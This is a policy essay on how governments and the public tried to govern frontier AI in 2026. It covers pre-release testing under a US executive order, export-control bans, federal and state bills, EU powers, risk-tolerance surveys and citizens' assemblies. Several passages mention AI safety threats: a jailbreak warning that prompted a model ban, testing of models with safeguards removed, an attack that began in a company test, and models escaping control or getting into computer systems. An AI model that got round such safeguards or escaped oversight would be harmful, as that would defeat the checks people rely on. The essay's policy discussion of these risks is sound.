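In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from the public. It gave selected organizations early access so that they could repair their systems. White House officials then drafted an executive order (an instruction from the president to federal agencies, which needs no vote in Congress). The draft invited developers to show such models to the government up to 90 days before release, but included no penalties or licence requirement.

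Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May. Hours before the ceremony, his former AI adviser David Sacks passed on Silicon Valley's objections by phone, according to Lee (2026) in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, and the White House called off the signing. The next day, Trump justified the decision by saying the order would make it harder for America to stay ahead of China. Three senior officials, including Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, revived the order, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and Trump signed it on 2 June. The main change from the leaked draft was that a 90-day period had been cut to 30 days, according to the blogger thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

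The same blogger thinks the shorter window is better because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle, and that may be right. But a cost-benefit analysis would have compared what testers could find in the extra 60 days with the drawbacks of the delay, and the government published no such comparison. Formal cost-benefit review covers binding agency rules, and participation under this order was voluntary.

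*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, sets out how the review should work. Agencies first design a classified test of how well a model can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, consults other officials and decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory licence or permit for AI models.

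The NSA therefore makes the estimate, and it has to consider only the danger of a cyberattack. The threshold doesn't depend on whether a model could escape its developer's control, put people out of work or help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody has to estimate the model's benefits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does examine some of the other dangers, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. This lets CAISI test the models more thoroughly than ordinary use would allow, but these tests too depend on the developers' agreement.

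Dean Ball, who favours private certifiers, called the order a mistake. He asked what intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer, and complained that researchers without security clearance might not know whether the order covered the model they were training. Neil Chilson, another critic of AI regulation, liked the shorter window but pointed out that the government has no deadline for deciding whether the order covers a model, or for advising on which partners may have it. Officials could use either gap to favour one company over another.

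People concerned about AI safety worry that the review window is counted back from release, which leaves a gap while a model is being used or tested internally. Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer, said Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the American government knew of it. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a company's own test, so a review that starts shortly before release might have come too late to prevent it.

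The agencies also had to do the new work with the money and people they already had. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, for which the department had not specifically requested funds. One of the Treasury's partners in that work is CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) says recent cuts to CISA's staff and budget have weakened its ability to detect and respond to threats. The law firm also expects Congress to ask how changes of leadership and staff have affected the federal testing centre, which the government has renamed twice.

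### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the framework by the order's 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about the framework on 4 August, according to Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Smaller developers complained, and in September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the government to publish the document. The preview had largely left out open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

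The government has still not published the framework, as far as press reports up to early December show. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Neither side has to disclose which models the government has reviewed, according to CBS News (2026), though Altman has said that OpenAI submitted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

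Officials have a fair reason to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile state could learn which weaknesses the NSA considers most useful. But this is a poor reason to hide the procedure. Universities keep exam papers secret but publish the exam date and pass mark. While the procedure is hidden, nobody outside the government can check whether it weighs anything besides cyber risk or treats companies alike. Forecasters also have no basis for estimating how much the reviews reduce the risk.

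Ball suspects a less flattering reason for the secrecy: officials could not agree on a better threshold than the amount of computing power used in training. That measure is useful because a developer knows it in advance. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls it a screen rather than a definition of risk, because later fine-tuning can make a model more capable with very little extra computation.

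The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a consultant who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the advanced open models from Chinese developers. He is right that a Chinese company has little reason to volunteer for a review by the NSA. The order therefore affects Chinese developers least, even though fear of China nearly stopped it in May.

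### Two models held back in June

Two other decisions in the same month suggest that the American government could bind a frontier developer at least in some ways, though the order alone might suggest that it could not.

Less than two weeks after the signing, the administration banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Officials relied on export controls, so they needed no new law. Anthropic was required to suspend access to the model, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Brennan Center (2026), which studies law and policy, called the ban "chaotic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent trigger was Amazon's warning about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release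 its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

These cases count against the claim that existing bodies are too slow. A government restricted two of the most capable models in the world within one month. The binding decisions came first and took days, whereas Landemore's proposed consultation would leave them until last.

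The other steps fared worse. Transformer objects that the decision on Fable 5 followed no formal test or agreed threshold, came after customers had started using the model, and applied a law written for other purposes. It adds that the government was already in dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether officials wanted to protect the public or to punish a company they disliked. Much of the burden of the ban also fell on foreign users, who had no say in it. The ban may still have been right if the model was as dangerous as officials feared, but they published nothing that would let anyone else judge.

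Whether the government could do this regularly depends on the law. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without authority from Congress, and courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried. If courts treat a model's output as protected speech, even a licensing law passed by Congress would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to appeal, and a secret threshold would be hard to reconcile with those requirements. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Companies that sell to the federal government have an obvious reason to cooperate, and few would want to be treated as Anthropic was. This pressure can work well on a few large American companies for as long as the president wants to apply it, but the public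 has no right to insist that he does.

### Congress and the price of a national law

Congress could supply the missing authority. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer called it the best and most serious AI safety bill so far.

Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and every frontier developer would have had to hire one. The audits would have taken place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The auditor would first have checked whether the company was following its own safety plan, and then whether the plan was adequate to address catastrophic risks. If not, the auditor would have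 recommended changes. The draft apparently did not require the company to make them, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

With that change, the plan would have been the closest American equivalent to drug approval. Someone other than the developer would have estimated the risk, and that estimate would have been binding. But the auditors would not have had to consider a model's benefits, whereas the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms. CAISI would have received $100 million a year to run the system and do its other work, while the FDA spends roughly $7 billion a year.

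In exchange, the draft would have preempted (overridden) state laws on AI model development for three years, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In Transformer's view, Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the November elections. Some senior Republicans considered the preemption too narrow, and the party's House leaders were reportedly sceptical of the bill.

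Supporters of the draft argued that time was short. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, wanted to accept the deal so that the government could start building the institutions it would need, rather than wait months or years for a better Congress. Opponents could answer that Congress had never passed a frontier safety law and that preemption would have blocked the only legislatures that had. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

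On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version with what she calls "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive, and the federal law would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). She also wants disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. He still hoped to pass the July bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое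 регулирование ИИ* (2026).

The Democrats who refused the June deal will probably get better terms for the states, but the country has gone at least six months longer without a federal law. Whether the better terms are worth the delay depends on how fast AI advances. Six months is a minor loss on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but on Amodei's it might be a sizeable part of the time available.

An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also measures savings to the federal budget, so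 it barely counts the benefit to people whom state laws protect from harm. Lobbyists have an incentive to produce such numbers, and Congress had no independent analysis of the bill to compare with this one.

### After the elections of 3 November

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

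Even with a majority, the Democrats face several obstacles to passing laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats will need four Republicans. Trump can veto whatever passes, even if most voters support it. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. If the Democrats win no further seats, they would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

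Democrats can also obstruct one another. Before the elections, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their committees' powers. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer won re-election as party leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea. If Congress keeps its usual structure, separate committees will deal with chip exports, consumer protection and military uses, and none will have the task of weighing AI's possible benefits as a whole against its possible harms.

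The new majority can investigate without anyone's permission, which may be its most useful power in the short run. Committees can subpoena the testing framework and the companies' incident reports. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes when a system malfunctions or an attacker compromises it. A committee that obtained such evidence would give Congress a better basis for a decision, even if the president blocked Congress from acting on it.

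### An accord with deadlines but no penalties

Meanwhile, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies had signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump now requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general.

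On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and agreed on the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By the end of December each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process to keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January it should have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

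If the companies keep to the dates, they will have their auditors about three months after signing, while the Great American AI Act made no progress towards a vote in six months. But the companies pick the auditors and write the standards. Under the June draft, the government would have licensed the auditors, who could have told a company that its standards were too low.

Courts might still give the accord some force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that signed nothing. Someone suing a developer for negligence could argue that a careful company would have done what its rivals had promised. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell regulators. This advice shows a weakness of relying on promises,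 because companies will be more cautious about making them if they carry more legal weight.

### State and European laws

Binding rules for frontier developers do exist, and the states and the European Union wrote them. The table also includes two international efforts.

| Measure | Who estimates the effects | Whose losses count | Who can block or weaken it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
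| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mainly the developers themselves | People harmed in a catastrophe | Governors, courts, Congress | Large frontier developers |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers, checked by the European Commission | Mainly people in the EU | The Commission, EU courts, later amendments | Any company offering such models in the EU |
| US-China dialogue | Each government for itself | Each country's own citizens | Either government | Nobody |
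| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Everyone, in principle | Any state that ignores it | Nobody |

California passed a frontier AI law on its second attempt. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 after heavy lobbying by the industry, then asked for the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. A year after the veto, he signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. California's example shows that a government can pause to collect evidence and still legislate within a year.

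SB 53's weakness is its small penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A company that stands to gain $0.5 trillion, like the one in the illustrative example, would not change its plans to avoid such a penalty. The law is better understood as a way to get evidence out of company files than as a way to stop a dangerous project.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a bill forbidding developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone would have had to weigh the risk against something to decide whether it was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, a bill that adds outside audits, but Transformer notes that the auditors check only whether a company follows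 its own plan.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. After xAI and the federal Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. But lobbying does not always succeed. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite the industry's request for a veto, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

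The European Union has stronger powers on paper than any American state. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

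These powers are the best evidence that elected governments can bind frontier developers, including those based abroad, through an open process. A parliament and 27 national governments approved the rules, and anyone can read them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. The law requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether building the next model would do more good than harm. A company can also avoid most of the law by keeping its newest model out of Europe.

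### Rivalry between countries

No state or trading bloc can bind developers everywhere, so the last step eventually needs an agreement between governments. American policy in 2026 has mostly moved away from such an agreement. At the Delhi summit in February, the head of the American delegation promoted "real AI sovereignty" and the rejection of global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had focused heavily on safety. MeriTalk reports that the Delhi declaration stressed voluntary measures led by industry. By late June, nearly three dozen countries had signed an American declaration that favours growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

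The usual justification is the race with China, but American policy has not always put that race first. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 deliveries. On 21 May, Trump refused to sign an order on voluntary testing because America might lose its lead. The approved chips would probably have narrowed that lead more than a 90-day review. The administration seems to have let concern about rivalry block a safety measure that some companies disliked more readily than chip sales that Nvidia wanted.

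After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology. These could provide some of the assurance that a stag hunt needs, since each side could ask what the other was doing, but they don't limit what developers in either country may build. Xi and President Biden set a more concrete precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement didn't require either country to give up anything it wanted, as a shared limit on frontier AI would.

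The United Nations gives standing to more people than any other body. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It also created a panel of 40 scientists to summarize the evidence in reports that must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. At the Dialogue, a country with no AI industry can describe losses that the United States and China would not count, but the meetings produce a summary by their chairs, which developers don't have to follow.

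## Surveys of the public and citizens' assemblies

At the UN Dialogue, diplomats speak for billions of people, few of whom have been asked about AI. A survey could put the same questions to a large sample of them, but most would answer within seconds. A citizens' assembly gives a small group of randomly selected people time to hear evidence and deliberate before they recommend or decide. Either method can supply some of the values that a cost-benefit analysis needs, but the results aren't binding unless someone with authority has agreed to act on them.

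### What people tell pollsters

Nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to regulate AI, as Rose reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026). They agree much less about how to regulate it and whom to trust to do so. In one survey that Rose cites, people trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry.

Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast and 46% think its risks outweigh its benefits. The campaign's summary describes that 46% as "most" Australians, although it is less than half. The polling company Roy Morgan surveyed 3,543 adults by text message in October 2025 and found that 65% thought AI "creates more problems than it solves", while 35% thought the opposite. Those two answers add up to 100%, so undecided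 people had to choose one, which may explain much of the gap between 46% and 65%.

A quarter of Roy Morgan's respondents also said AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years. That figure is hard to interpret, because someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably answer either yes or no.

A legislator can learn from poll answers like these which direction people favour, but not how far they would go. Someone who favours more regulation might want a testing rule that delays each release by a few weeks, or a permanent ban. Frazier (2026) similarly writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling provides only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals.

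### How much risk people would accept

A few researchers have asked about the trade-off itself. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians (technical report, November 2025). Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

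These respondents tolerate far less risk than the economic models justify. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, an AI that adds 20 years to people's remaining lives is worth a risk of up to 33%, but half the Australians refused a 1% risk even when the benefits included a solution to climate change. The survey only partly supports Häggström's guess that an average person would refuse a 1% risk, because half of the respondents did not refuse it, even for a smaller reward than the one he imagined.

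The figure of one half matters if a society decides by majority vote. Acceptable levels of risk run in order from low to high, so this is the kind of question on which Duncan Black showed that the median voter's favourite wins. If half the voters refuse a 1% risk and the other half accept it, the median limit is about 1%. Noetel cites forecasts of between 2% and 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. A government that took its probabilities from those forecasters and its values from this survey would refuse the technology even at the lowest forecast, unless it expected larger benefits than the survey offered. (Respondents and forecasters may also have meant different things by a catastrophe.)

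Most of Noetel's respondents chose a ten-year delay that, on Bostrom's figures, would reduce their own life expectancy. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 after a successful launch. Launching at once with a 5% risk gives an average of 1,330 years of life. Waiting ten years to lower the risk to 0.5% gives about 1,090, because in his model more than a fifth of people die before the launch. The respondents may also care about humanity's survival, which his calculation leaves out. Or they may not have thought of the people who would die while waiting for a cure. As Noetel describes the question, it mentioned the length of the delay but not those deaths, so we can't tell from the answers which explanation is right.

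Surveys that ask people to name a price have a further problem, because the answers often depend little on quantity. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People might likewise pay the same to reduce extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point as by ten points. The majority support for a 50-year delay may be another sign of this insensitivity, since that delay is five times as long as a 10-year one. Researchers could test for it by asking different groups about different risks. If half of one group refuse a 1% risk and half of another refuse a risk of one in a million, neither group is weighing the risk against the benefits.

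Noetel's headline result is less informative about trade-offs. 94% of respondents said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. The expert forecasts imply expected deaths at least 4,000 times higher. But respondents could agree to the aviation standard without giving anything up, and the same people presumably travel by car, which is much more dangerous than flying, because they value the convenience.

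Specialists are also concerned about the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for American leadership in AI. The sample was only 111 people, and the work was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. "At or above" also groups experts who would stop with those barely willing to continue.

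### The same public, moved by different things

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by advocates, aimed to find which warnings would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups.

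Americans may strongly object to the risk of extinction even though messages about it scored low. In this method, some theme has to come last even if people care a great deal about all six. A mother may find a message about chatbots and children more compelling because she can do something about it, and still refuse a 1% chance that everyone dies. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people avoid messages about extinction partly because thinking about death makes them anxious.

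The test is more directly relevant to whether politicians will respond. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians can safely ignore an 80% majority if few of those people base their vote on the issue. AI may be becoming a higher priority for voters in the United States, where public opposition to data centres is growing, as Frazier notes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026).

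People's estimates of the risk can also change within an evening. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then took questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer.

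Among the 15 people who said they knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. These groups are too small to conclude much about experts, but the result for newcomers is a reason for caution about relying on first impressions or a single speaker.

The event is a poor guide to public opinion. The audience chose to attend, the speaker helped write up the results, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with him. Before he spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70% of voters agreed, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares did improve on the usual expert surveys in one respect, by telling people to assume that companies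 would proceed largely unimpeded. The answers therefore refer to a particular option, as the estimates in a cost-benefit analysis must.

### How a citizens' assembly works

Suppose a government wants an assembly of 100 people to recommend the highest risk that frontier developers may impose on the public. Organizers might send letters to 20,000 random addresses and receive 1,000 replies from people willing to take part. They then draw 100 of those names by lot so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region, education and perhaps attitude to AI. Matching on attitude helps because people who worry about AI, or love it, are more likely to reply.

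The members then hear from experts and campaigners on several sides, and can usually ask for more witnesses. They discuss the evidence in groups of about eight, with a facilitator who keeps a few people from doing all the talking. The groups draft recommendations, and the whole assembly votes on them.

The size of the assembly and its voting rule affect how far the public can rely on the result. If 55% of the population would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, a majority of a random group of 100 people would still reject it about 13% of the time. A two-thirds majority is much less likely to arise by chance. If the population were evenly split, 67 or more of the 100 members would support the proposal less than once in 1,000 draws. But a two-thirds rule also makes it harder to change the default, so if companies can go ahead unless the assembly votes for a limit, the rule favours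 the companies.

The last step is to link the assembly to an authority that can act on its recommendations. In the best-known success, 99 Irish citizens spent five weekends between late 2016 and April 2017 on the country's constitutional ban on abortion, which politicians had been reluctant to address. They recommended allowing abortion, a parliamentary committee studied their report, and in May 2018 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. In France, 150 citizens met for seven weekends and made 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without a filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. The members later gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its response. The Irish assembly had more effect because voters could make its main recommendation law.

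Citizens' assemblies are no longer rare. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*.

### What earlier exercises on AI changed

Taiwan has the clearest example of a public consultation related to AI that led to a law. In March 2024 its digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers about online scam advertisements, many of them made with AI. About 450 of the people who volunteered met online in small groups for a day. They supported making platforms check who was paying for advertisements and holding the platforms liable for losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar provisions. The law might have passed without the consultation, since few people would defend scam advertisements, but the case shows that a consultation can lead to binding rules for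 technology companies within months when a government wants it to.

Anthropic's 2023 exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, had a more technical purpose. Roughly 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how an AI model should behave, and could add their own. Anthropic compiled the statements that had broad support across different opinion groups into a "public constitution" and trained a model on it. Landemore notes that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. So public input can change a model's behaviour, sometimes for the better. But Anthropic did not repeat the public exercise for the new Claude constitution it published in January 2026. A small internal team wrote that document, with advice from outside experts and from the model itself.

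Other companies' efforts had even less visible effect. In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of collecting public opinion. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and later held two forums on generative AI with over 1,000 participants each. Participants in the AI forums discussed matters such as whether a chatbot should be open with its users and how long it should keep their data, but nobody asked them how fast Meta should develop more capable models.

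Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the EU in early 2024, but a six-month presidency has little power to carry out long-term recommendations. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that Canadian assemblies on online expression recommended a digital regulator and an ombudsperson's office. Two contributors, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, looked at online consultations in the United States and Singapore. They warn that such platforms can attract many participants but give them no real influence unless an institution has committed to respond.

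A global assembly held for the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow had the same weakness, because the governments at the summit were free to ignore its declaration. Organizers used a lottery weighted by population to choose places around the world, and local groups recruited 100 people from them. The members met online and wrote the declaration. In 2024, Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, described plans for a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly. A project of that name now supports efforts to bring citizens into the UN's discussions on AI, but it has no authority over UN member states.

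### The proposals of 2026

Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI. It would be independent of governments and companies so that all sides could trust its reports on a shared slowdown. A stag hunt requires this trust because each side benefits from cooperating only if the others do too. They see an opening because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have said they want to slow down, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown.

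A global citizens' assembly of 100 people, chosen in proportion to population, would include about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. That is fair if everyone counts equally, but the American government would have to trust a body in which its citizens held four seats and believe that the Chinese members could speak freely. An assembly is also better suited to deciding how much risk is tolerable than to finding out whether a company has exceeded that limit. It would need inspectors to check this, and the companies or their governments would have to give them access to the companies' systems.

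Landemore's separate plan from August is for a global constitution, with a first draft based on AI interviews. People would then discuss it online with the help of AI facilitators. National assemblies and referendums would follow, and a final global assembly could confirm or replace the earlier drafts. If AI advances faster than expected, the world would at least have the first draft. She relies partly on reputation to enforce the constitution, but those who refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable arrangements for buying chips. Excluding them would require the cooperation of the governments and companies that control the chips, some of which may themselves refuse to take part.

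Kevin Frazier's proposal has a smaller aim and a more definite means of enforcement. After a three-month briefing, 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years on a People's AI Constitution Council. They would choose three constitutions from drafts submitted by AI companies, research organizations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The federal government would then buy only models trained on one of the three. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would examine the drafts for gaps and risks, and could call the council back if AI changed enough to make a constitution inadequate.

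No company would have to take part, but Frazier expects few to give up federal contracts and large private customers to come to prefer the same standard. That might work for ordinary products. In 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is enough to make a company adjust a product but not to make it abandon a project it expects to be worth hundreds of billions. Developers could also keep training other models, including the ones they use internally, on principles the council didn't choose, and they would still decide how capable to make the next model.

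The Citizens' Track tries to bring ordinary people into the UN Dialogue. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and dozens of other groups, and Citizens' Track on AI describes its aim as putting community assemblies and global deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". The Track launched a white paper around the July meeting in Geneva, then sent recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September began designing a toolkit for local assemblies. Connected by Data now acts as the Track's interim secretariat. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had already suggested that paying existing assemblies to take up AI would be a cheap way to begin. For example, a standing assembly on climate change could consider the environmental effects of data centres.

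Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier proposed giving citizens more direct power over one company, by adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the appointed members with one. But a board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive is sometimes not enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave.

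| Proposal | What people would decide | Who would have to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Global assembly (Landemore and Tang) | A safe pace for frontier AI | Nobody by law; developers and governments would slow down if they trusted its reports |
| Global consultation and constitution (Landemore) | What AI should do and never do | Nobody by law; those who refused might lose research partners or chips |
| People's AI Constitution Council (Frazier) | Three model constitutions | Developers that want certain federal contracts |
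| Citizens' Track | Recommendations to the UN Dialogue | Nobody |
| Assembly on OpenAI's board | The board's decisions | OpenAI's managers |

### Fearful voters and slanted briefings

Critics of these proposals say that voters fear new technology and would stop it. The Australian survey gives them some support, since half of its respondents turned down a large benefit because of a 1% risk. But Swiss voters have been more selective. In 1998, two-thirds of them refused to ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms. Seven years later, 56% approved a five-year ban on growing modified crops, which parliament has extended several times and which is still in force. So voters can tell one use of a technology from another, but the extensions support Bostrom's worry that a temporary pause might become permanent.

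Ignorance doesn't explain the fear well either. At Harvard, people who knew a lot about the arguments arrived with risk estimates similar to those of people who knew little. Many employees of AI companies want a slowdown too. Europeans also seem to combine approval with caution. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which over 60% viewed AI and robots at work positively, while 84% wanted careful management to protect privacy and openness. If an informed assembly still refused a risk that Jones's planner would accept, its refusal would be evidence about people's values, which a cost-benefit analysis is supposed to include.

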